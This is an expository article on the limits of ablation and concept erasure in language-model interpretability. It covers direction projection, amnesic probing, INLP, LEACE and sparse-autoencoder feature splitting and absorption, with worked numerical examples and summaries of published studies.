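# The limits of ablation in interpretability: what is removed when a concept is removed from a language model

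## What does it mean to remove a concept from a language model?

Ablation is an experimental method in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A researcher deletes or neutralises part of a network's internal activity during a run, lets the computation continue, and compares the result with that of an undisturbed run. In language models, researchers use ablation to find out what a concept does. If deleting the internal trace of "soccer" stops a model from naming the sport, the trace was presumably involved in naming it. But researchers cannot access the trace directly. They delete a mathematical estimate of it, so their conclusions about what the concept does depend on how accurate the estimate is.

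### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that process the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. At the bottom of the stack this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. Every layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update (leaving out some rescaling) as

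h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, Attn_ℓ is the output of the attention module, which mostly moves information between token positions, and MLP_ℓ is the output of a block that transforms information within one position. Each layer adds these outputs to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

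Suppose a prompt asks a model to think of a sport and name it. Before the model answers, its residual stream must contain something that favours "Soccer" over "Rugby". The usual guess about what form this takes is the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction, given by a unit vector v, and the dot product v·h measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. The weak version has decent support, because adding such directions to activations changes what models write. Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

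A second guess, called the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent concepts as overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and models seem to represent far more concepts than that. On a sheet of paper, two arrows can be at right angles, but a third can't be perpendicular to both. With thousands of dimensions, a huge number of arrows can be almost perpendicular, with a little interference between them. This would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise in networks that have neurons to spare.

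### Projecting out a direction

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe ablation as disabling elements of a system to learn which of them it needs in order to function. The element can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. For a single concept these are blunt choices, since a neuron that responds to soccer may respond to three other things as well. Researchers therefore often delete a direction instead. They measure the component of the activation along v and subtract it:

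h′ = h − (v·h)v

Suppose, in two dimensions, that v = (0.6, 0.8) represents soccer and the activation is h = (4, 2). The soccer reading is v·h = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Subtracting 4v = (2.4, 3.2) from h leaves h′ = (1.6, −1.2). The new reading is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0, so h′ has no component along the soccer direction.

Now let a second direction, w = (1, 0), represent rugby. The ablation reduces the rugby reading from 4 to 1.6, even though it targets only soccer, because the two directions overlap (v·w = 0.6). The reduction is always (v·h)(v·w), so for a given soccer reading v·h, it is close to zero when the directions are nearly perpendicular and grows as they overlap more. One would expect the directions for closely related concepts to overlap substantially.

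Subtracting the component sets the soccer reading to zero, but the researcher can set it to any value c by using h′ = h − (v·h)v + cv. The table continues the example, with invented values for the average text and a text about rugby.

| What replaces the soccer component | c | h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| The mean reading over many texts | 1.5 | (2.5, 0) |
| The reading from another input, here a text about rugby | 0.5 | (1.9, −0.8) |

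Replacing the soccer reading with zero or with its mean removes the same information, because either way the reading becomes identical for every input. The two methods differ in how normal the resulting vector is for the layers above. If the soccer reading usually stays around 1.5, those layers may rarely have received a zero, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that zeros can cause disruptions of their own. A value taken from another input is realistic, but it replaces correct information with incorrect information, which is not quite the same as removing it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also describe a newer option, optimal ablation, in which the researcher searches for the constant that harms the model's performance least.

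### Why researchers intervene at all

A researcher can look for a concept more easily by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a passage is about soccer. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. However, a probe can be accurate even when the model makes little or no use of that information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words from their context. They took six properties of words, mostly grammatical, and trained a probe to predict each one from BERT's internal vectors. To remove a property, they projected out the directions its probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then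 passed the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

One property was whether a word begins a phrase. The probe detected it with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing it barely changed word prediction accuracy, which was 94.00% before and 94.21% after. For part of speech (noun, verb and so on), the probe was 92% accurate, and removal cut word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. So BERT's activations contained both properties in easily readable form, but only removing part of speech hurt the predictions. Across all six properties, the probe's accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to support a firm conclusion.

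Two controls support this reading. Elazar and colleagues had deleted 264 directions to remove part of speech. To test whether losing that many directions would hurt the model regardless of what they encoded, they deleted 264 at random, and accuracy fell only to 89.65%. They also gave the true part-of-speech labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, and accuracy recovered fully. When they did the same for the grammatical relation between a word and the rest of its sentence, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so removing that property had evidently removed other information too.

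The phrase result comes from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-start information had a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.46%. An ablation tests whether a model uses information for one task at one place in the network, and Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT handles phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

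*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares their removal method with two newer ones. It reports that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions the older method had picked. This did not happen with the newer methods. The finding casts more doubt on the part-of-speech result than on the phrase result. Performance dropped when part-of-speech information was removed, but the drop may have come from other information the method removed with it. Removing phrase information did no harm, and that result is, if anything, more convincing if the method removed too much.

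### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by removing the component and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. By that measure, part of speech scores 0.34 in the BERT experiment and phrase starts score about zero.

Conversely, a component is sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own. The usual test runs the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, inserts the component from a run that had it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes an experiment close to this. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it was about to answer "Soccer". They subtracted the activation's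 component along a soccer direction, added an equally large one along a rugby direction, and the model answered "Rugby". The rugby component was enough to change the answer, but the prompt had already asked for a sport and the rest of the activation was unchanged, and sufficiency always depends on background conditions like these.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. After A B C A B, they help the model predict C. In small models, ablating them damages the ability to pick up patterns from the prompt, so they are necessary for it. They are not sufficient, because they depend on an earlier head that has marked each token with the identity of the one before it. A component can be sufficient but unnecessary when a model holds two working copies of the same information,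 so deleting one may change nothing. According to Barez and colleagues, the subnetworks that researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Four meanings of "the concept"

When a paper reports that its experimenters "removed the concept of soccer", the phrase can refer to any of four things.

1. The human concept: the game itself, with its goals and offside rule, which most of the world calls football.
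2. The model's representation: whatever pattern of activity the model itself uses to carry soccer, possibly spread over many layers and positions and possibly in more than one form.
3. The learned approximation: the direction, set of directions or other object that a researcher has estimated and labelled "soccer".
4. The deleted components: the particular numbers that the experiment changed, at certain layers and token positions, with a certain replacement value.

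An experimenter acts on the fourth but wants to draw a conclusion about the first. That inference takes three steps, and each can fail.

A model's concepts may not match human ones. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no human name. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) precisely defines this possible mismatch for the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts. Suppose C is the set of all inputs about soccer and θ is the set of all inputs that switch on a chosen group of units. The units detect soccer if θ covers all of C, and they separate soccer if θ equals C. The error is the size of the region where the two sets differ, counting both the soccer texts that the units miss and the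 other texts that they wrongly include. Detection is a much weaker condition than separation, and it allows one unit to cover several concepts and several units to cover one. A unit that responds to every ball game detects soccer, but deleting it also removes rugby and basketball.

The approximation may also not match the representation. Researchers have found a single direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only or complete representation of refusal in the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how much two reasonable approximations can differ. It builds concept directions in two ways. The first, the Jacobian lens, gives every vocabulary token a direction based on how small changes in the activations affect, on average, the model's tendency to produce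 that token now or later. The second takes the activation just before the model answers a request like "Tell me about soccer" and subtracts the average activation for 100 other concepts. The sixteen best-fitting lens directions captured a median of only 6–7% of the variance in vectors of the second kind, so deleting the part they capture would leave most of such a vector intact.

How much each part of a concept's representation matters depends on the behaviour being tested. In the experiment on naming a chosen item, swapping along the small lens part put the intended word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the large remainder, scaled to the same strength. The small part therefore had much more effect on naming, but the other 93% may still affect other things the model does with soccer.

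Even with a perfect approximation, the researcher has to decide where to delete the direction, and the rest of the network keeps running afterwards. In the same experiment, the researchers suspected that later layers were using the remainder to write the concept back into the lens directions. When they held those directions at their undisturbed values in every layer, the 5% dropped to zero. Later layers could similarly rebuild a concept deleted at only one layer. Deleting it at one token position also leaves the other positions untouched, so attention can copy information about soccer from any earlier position where it remains.

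## How much of a concept is left when the removed direction is only approximate?

Suppose a model represents soccer by adding a vector a·u to the residual stream, where u is a unit vector and a measures how strongly the current text is about soccer. The researcher doesn't know u, so they estimate it with a unit vector v and delete that direction instead. How much of the soccer representation survives depends on c = u·v, the cosine of the angle θ between the two directions. A perfect estimate has c = 1, and a direction unrelated to soccer has c near 0.

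### The share that survives

Projecting out v subtracts the component of a·u along v, which is ac, and leaves

a·u − ac·v

The component of this remainder along u is a − ac² = a(1 − c²), so the share of the concept that survives along its own direction is 1 − c². That share is 19% at c = 0.9, 51% at c = 0.7, and 91% at c = 0.3. To get it below 5%, the researcher needs a cosine above about 0.975.

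An estimated direction can be far better than chance and still remove little of the concept when it is deleted. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a small modern language model, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.016. An estimate with c = 0.3 is far above that, so a researcher could reasonably say that it reflects something real about soccer, but deleting it removes only 9% of the concept.

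Whether the surviving share matters depends on how later layers use it, which can't be worked out from the geometry alone. If a later layer compares the soccer and rugby signals and favours the stronger one, a soccer signal that falls from 10 to 1.9 still beats a rugby signal of 1. If the layer responds only to strong signals, removing 81% may be enough to stop it responding. The calculation also ignores the rest of the activation, which usually has some component along v. The ablation removes that too, just as deleting soccer lowered the rugby reading in the earlier example.

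### Subtracting more to compensate

Subtracting more of v can remove all of the soccer component, but v also contains something other than soccer. We can write v = c·u + sin θ·e, where e is a unit vector perpendicular to u that represents whatever else the estimate picked up. Subtracting k·v leaves a component of a − kc along u, which reaches zero at k = a/c. Subtracting (a/c)v therefore removes the soccer component but adds −(a·tan θ)e.

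| Cosine c | Amount of v that projection subtracts | Share left along u | Amount of v needed to cancel u | Length of the unwanted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99a | 2% | 1.01a | 0.14a |
| 0.9 | 0.90a | 19% | 1.11a | 0.48a |
| 0.7 | 0.70a | 51% | 1.43a | 1.02a |
| 0.3 | 0.30a | 91% | 3.33a | 3.18a |

At c = 0.7, the unwanted vector is already slightly longer than the soccer signal it replaces. Its direction depends on the error in the estimate. If the estimate of soccer leaned towards rugby, cancelling soccer completely would push the model away from rugby.

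Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses Anthropic's July 2026 study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He argues that the Jacobian lens, which averages over ordinary text, gives noisy directions even for the concepts it can reach. He therefore expects ablations to remove only "a fraction of the concept". Negative steering, which subtracts a chosen multiple of the direction, may be justified to compensate, but he warns that it also steers the model with the error in the vector. He reasons from first principles and doesn't estimate c.

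One of Nanda's own experiments looks like a case of this. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Four Chinese tokens with meanings like "what does it mean" tended to appear in the lens readings for ambiguous sentences. When they steered against these tokens' directions, the model recognised less often that a prompt called for spotting a pun, continuing a rhyme or joining in wordplay. In a hand-picked example, the prompt was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The unsteered model explained the pun, while the steered model praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. Ablating the same directions was "largely ineffective".

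A low cosine would explain both results, since ablation would remove a few percent of the concept and strong steering would remove much more. However, strong steering along a poor estimate also adds a large unwanted vector, which alone could make a model miss puns. The experimenters raised the steering strength, separately for each prompt and vector, to the highest value at which the model stayed coherent. Coherent text shows that the model wasn't badly broken, but the unwanted vector could still have been large. Nanda calls the results preliminary and concedes that it is always hard to rule out that steering is just breaking the model.

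### Directions that overlap

Researchers often want to delete several directions together, such as soccer and rugby. If the directions overlap, deleting them one after the other doesn't fully remove both. Let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stand for soccer, w = (1, 0, 0) for rugby, and let the activation be h = (4, 2, 5), so that the reading along each direction is 4. Projecting out soccer gives (1.6, −1.2, 5), and projecting out rugby from that gives (0, −1.2, 5). The rugby reading is now zero, but the second step has partly undone the first by moving the soccer reading from zero to −0.96. Measuring both components at the start and subtracting both is worse, because it subtracts the overlap twice and takes both readings to −2.4.

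The right procedure removes the whole plane that v and w span. After projecting out v, the researcher takes the part of w that is perpendicular to v, rescales it to the unit vector (0.8, −0.6, 0), and projects that out. The result is (0, 0, 5), where both readings are zero. For any number of independent directions, placed as the columns of a matrix V, the joint projection is

h′ = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh

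Joint projection has a drawback when two of the directions are nearly parallel, as two estimates of the same concept can be. The second axis of the plane they span is then the small difference between the estimates, rescaled to unit length. Much of that difference may be estimation error, in which case deleting it removes something that has little to do with the concept.

### Reading directions and writing directions

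Even a direction that detects a concept very well can be the wrong one to delete. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). The pattern, or writing direction, is the direction along which the data move when the concept changes. The filter, or reading direction, consists of the weights of the best linear detector.

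A concept's writing direction can differ from its reading direction. For example, let s be 1 for texts about soccer and −1 for all others, and let n be an unrelated property that also varies between texts, such as formality, with an average of zero. Suppose the activation is h = (s + n, n). Changing s moves only the first coordinate, so the writing direction is (1, 0). But formality also moves the first coordinate, which makes it a noisy measure of soccer. A good detector subtracts the second coordinate to cancel the formality, since (s + n) − n = s. The reading direction is therefore (1, −1)/√2, and its cosine with the writing direction is 0.71.

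| Edit | Activation afterwards | Soccer information afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the reading direction | (s/2 + n, s/2 + n) | Half strength in each coordinate |
| Project out the writing direction | (0, n) | None |
| Subtract the detector's reading, s, along the writing direction | (n, n) | None |

After the first edit, the original detector outputs zero for every text, but a new detector that adds the coordinates instead of subtracting them still picks up soccer, with some noise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that, in general, projecting out the filter leaves a covariance between the activations and the concept, which another linear detector can pick up. Projecting out a single direction removes this covariance only if the direction is the pattern.

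In real models, a probe's weights and the pattern differ greatly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes, which separate hidden states that the paper labels "recovering" from ones it labels "failed". The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. At those values, projecting out the weights would leave 91% and 95% of the signal. The difference between the two groups' average activations, a much simpler estimate, had a median cosine of 0.99 with the pattern. It was also more stable over five trainings on different portions of the data. The two least similar differences in averages had a median cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the two least similar weight vectors.

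High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier has found the right direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts it tested. There were far fewer examples than dimensions, so many different directions would have separated them equally well. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that unrelated patterns in the training data also change the direction of a classifier's weights, which is the same problem as with formality.

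An ablation is meant to stop the model's later layers from reading the concept, but those layers have reading directions of their own. Suppose the concept is present with strength a along a unit vector u, and the researcher projects out a unit vector v whose cosine with u is c. A later layer that reads along r then receives a(r·u − c(r·v)), which is zero when r = v, whatever the value of c. Removing the direction that one part of the model reads along can therefore cut that part off from the concept completely while leaving most of the concept available to other parts.

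Jacobian-lens vectors are probably closer to reading directions than to writing directions, because they are computed from how outputs respond to small changes in the activation. If the lens finds the directions that the model reads when naming a concept, that would explain why the small lens part of each concept vector had so much effect on naming in Anthropic's study. The result is much weaker evidence of how well a lens ablation would block other uses of the concept.

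### Erasing a concept in rounds

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the first widely used erasure method, which deletes reading directions. Elazar and colleagues later used it on BERT. Each round trains a probe and projects the data onto the nullspace of its weights (the set of vectors the weights score as zero). The next probe is trained on data without the earlier directions, so its weights are perpendicular to all earlier ones. This avoids the problem of overlapping directions and makes the full sequence equivalent to one joint projection.

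Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it uses, on gender in GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers. A linear classifier initially separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

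The number of rounds INLP takes is a bad measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. In the soccer example, the model writes soccer along a single direction, but INLP needs two rounds to remove it. The first round deletes (1, −1)/√2, which leaves (s/2 + n, s/2 + n). A second classifier still detects soccer, and deleting its direction leaves (0, 0), which destroys the formality information as well. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between group averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relations between words less.

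Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove the grammatical relation between a word and its sentence. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 7.05%, but deleting 738 random directions instead lowered it to 12.31%, so almost all of the drop would have happened whatever the directions encoded. The researchers describe the removed information as only an approximation of the abstract property and advise caution about causal interpretations.

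Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that the method can go wrong from the first round. They proved that a probe will give some weight to a correlated feature that separates the hardest examples, even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. This happens because common training methods favour the classifier with the widest gap between the two groups, and a little weight on the correlated feature can widen the gap for those examples.

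Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents profession and the second represents gender, and a model classifies profession only by the sign of the first coordinate. The ideal gender direction is (0, 1), but a probe finds (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession have vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3). Projecting out the probe's direction moves them to (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.08, −1.56). The model now assigns them different professions, because the ablation has made its answer depend on gender.

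To test this empirically, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers didn't use it. Removing the concept correctly should not change their accuracy. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to be removed was the presence of negation words. After enough rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to chance whenever the data contained any correlation between negation and contradiction. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. In each case, a researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the concept.

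Stopping INLP early doesn't fix the problem. In a synthetic task where the two labels matched 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped at iteration 27, and by then the classifier depended on the concept more than it had at the start. A drop in performance therefore isn't enough to support an INLP result on its own. But these failures occurred over many rounds and with correlated labels, so they don't prove that every INLP result is wrong.

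### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the rounds with a formula. Their starting point is a theorem about linear guarding, which they define as follows. A set of activations linearly guards a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. Convex losses include the usual ones for training classifiers, such as cross-entropy. The theorem proves that this is equivalent to two simple conditions:

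- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every component of the activation has zero covariance with the concept label.

For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would get if every example in the class sat at the class average. If all the class averages are equal, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so it can do no better than a constant predictor.

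Many edits satisfy the conditions, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a concept with two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it is

h′ = h − d·g·(h − μ), with g = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Here d is the covariance between the activations and the concept (the writing direction), g is a rescaled reading direction, and μ is the average activation. The method measures the concept with the dot product g·(h − μ) and subtracts that amount along d. This is the third edit in the soccer example, which turned (s + n, n) into (n, n) and kept the formality information in both coordinates.

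*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting an ordinary steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, meaning equal variance in all directions and no correlations. Reading and writing directions would then be the same, so the cosines of 0.23 and 0.30 suggest that real activations are far from meeting these conditions. Projecting out the difference in averages still achieves linear guarding when the conditions don't hold, but it removes more than necessary.

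Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than guessing. LEACE removed 17, one fewer than the number of word classes. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so a claim about which layer uses a concept can depend on the erasure method.

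They then removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models from 2023 or earlier, and measured each model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an older method | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only, no model | 2.90 | 2.66 |

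SAL (spectral attribute removal) can satisfy the same guarantee as LEACE, yet it did about two and a half times as much damage to LLaMA 7B. The guarantee covers the removal of the concept but doesn't limit other damage to the model. LEACE may cause such damage too. With LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies would, and losing the difference between nouns and verbs seems unlikely to account for all of that. Editing every layer may have produced activations that the model had never encountered in training.

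### What survives linear erasure

"No linear classifier beats a constant guess" is slightly stronger than what the theorem proves, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose three soccer texts have readings of 1, 1 and −2 along some direction, and three other texts have readings of 0. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives the reading no weight. But the rule "soccer if the reading is above 0.5" classifies five of the six texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that, even with equal averages, a linear score can rank one group above the other more often than chance. In this example, the soccer text has the higher reading in two-thirds of the pairs of a soccer text and a non-soccer text.

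This matters because language models aren't linear. Their MLP blocks contain units that respond roughly like the rule above, staying near zero below a threshold and switching on past it. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds of INLP had left linear classifiers at chance, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also non-linear, scored no better than chance on the same task. The failure of a single non-linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information has gone.

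Belrose and colleagues defend linear erasure on the grounds that networks seem to encode many features in linear subspaces, so removing linear information may often be enough in practice. This argument has some force, since a probe that recovers gender doesn't show that the model itself does. But whether linear erasure is enough for a particular concept has to be tested, because it doesn't follow from the theorem. Removing non-linear information directly has proved difficult. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of non-linear probes to choose what to remove, but Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built for one kind of non-linear classifier have generalised poorly to others. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier from recovering a concept while preserving the rest of the activation.

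Information can also survive inside subgroups. Suppose soccer raises a reading by 1 in match reports and lowers it by 1 in rulebooks, while other texts show the reverse. With equal numbers of each, the averages match and the data linearly guard soccer. Within match reports alone, however, the reading identifies soccer perfectly, and a model that can tell a match report from a rulebook could use it. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender can likewise be guarded over a whole dataset but not among nurses, so they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* formally separates guarding over the whole dataset from guarding within each group that the task distinguishes. For a two-class concept, LEACE removes at most one direction (after rescaling the data to equal variance), and it guarantees guarding only over the whole dataset.

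Later layers can bring a concept back. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers above. With the input word visible, the later probes' accuracy fell by only about 6 to 13 percentage points when the erased layer was one of the first seven, and by 17 to 46 points when it was in the upper half. When a concept is erased at every layer, each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model may no longer match them. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit and apply LEACE one layer at a time, starting from the first, and fit each new eraser to activations already edited at the layers below.

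All of these methods estimate averages and covariances from a particular collection of text, and their guarantee holds for similar text. For other text, the cosine formula again gives the fraction of the concept that remains. For example, a writing direction estimated from encyclopaedia articles might have a cosine of 0.9 with the one the model uses in conversation. Projecting it out would then leave 19% of the concept in conversation, even though tests on more encyclopaedia articles would show perfect erasure.

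## How well do sparse autoencoders capture what is to be removed?

LEACE and the other erasure methods need labelled examples of a concept, such as texts about soccer and texts about other things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without labels or a choice of concepts in advance. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands of them, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. To remove soccer, a researcher looks for a dictionary entry that is active on soccer texts and deletes it. However, training does not guarantee that the dictionary has exactly one entry for soccer.

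### Training an SAE and deleting a feature

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients, one for each dictionary entry:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient f_i by a fixed unit vector d_i, called the decoder direction, and adds up the results (usually with a constant, omitted here):

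ĥ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

Researchers call each entry, with its coefficient and direction, a feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives a common training objective, which is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the coefficients, so most of them end up at zero on any given token. Some newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the second term and keep only the k largest coefficients. Neither training objective includes human concepts or what the model does with its activations. Researchers hope that if a model builds each activation from a few concept directions, minimising the loss will lead the SAE to use the same directions.

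The difference between the activation and its reconstruction, ε = h − ĥ, is the error term. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablates features by encoding the activation, setting the chosen coefficients to zero, decoding, and adding the original error term back. For a single feature, everything except one term cancels, which leaves

h′ = h − f_i d_i

Without the error term, the experiment would also delete everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that a publicly available SAE on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B produced reconstructions with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the activation. Roughly a fifth of the activation, by squared length, was therefore in the error term.

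Deleting a feature subtracts f_i, the encoder's estimate of the feature's coefficient, along the decoder direction d_i, whereas projecting out d_i would subtract the dot product d_i·h. The feature has a reading direction in the encoder and a separate writing direction in the decoder, which is an advantage over deleting a probe's weights. But the encoder also has a threshold, so on a token where f_i is zero, the ablation changes nothing, even if the activation h has a large component along d_i.

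### One concept in three features

Suppose an SAE has no feature for soccer in general but has one for matches, one for player transfers and one for clubs. Each feature's decoder direction combines the model's soccer direction u with a second direction specific to that feature. These second directions are perpendicular to u and to each other. All three features are active on a sentence about a club selling its striker after a match. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the error term lies along u.

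| Part of the activation | Coefficient | Cosine with u | Soccer signal it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches feature | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Transfers feature | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Clubs feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Error term | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 8.0 |

A researcher finds the matches feature, sees that all its strongest examples are about soccer, labels it "soccer" and deletes it. Half of the soccer signal remains. Deleting the transfers feature as well leaves 1.6, or 20%, and deleting all three leaves 0.4, or 5%. Ablating features cannot remove the last 0.4 because it is in the error term.

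If an article covers a player's transfer and mentions no matches, the feature for soccer matches has a coefficient of zero, so deleting that feature removes none of the article's soccer signal.

Projecting out the matches direction has a different effect. The activation's component along this direction is 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 8.2, which is more than the matches coefficient of 5 because other features overlap with the direction. Subtracting this component leaves a soccer signal of 1.44, or 18% of its original value, but also pushes the component specific to matches from 3 to −1.92. The same "soccer feature" can therefore give two quite different ablations, and readers need to know which one the researcher ran.

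### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is the division of one concept among several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If the model uses the general category, the dictionary no longer has a feature for it. Larger dictionaries often split concepts further.

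Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple split in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to find. A researcher can find them by training a small classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on until accuracy stops rising.

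In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to classify sentences by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They generated the sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct labels. Most features responded to only one property, but the classifiers' accuracy generally kept rising until they used about ten features. The best feature may hold much more than a tenth of the information about a property, but deleting only that feature will usually leave readable information in the others.

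### Feature absorption

When a feature splits, the resulting features at least have recognisable labels. In feature absorption, a term coined by Chanin and colleagues, a feature seems to track a general concept but does not activate on some of the concept's clearest examples, because a more specific feature represents the concept in those cases.

The sparsity penalty can cause an SAE feature to stay at zero on inputs where its concept is present. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with a unit vector p and the word "short" with a perpendicular unit vector q, so that its activation on "short" is p + q. An SAE with one feature along p and another along q needs a coefficient of 1 on each, for a total penalty of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along (p + q)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own with a coefficient of √2, which lowers the penalty to about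 1.41. The "starts with S" feature must then stay at zero on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include p twice.

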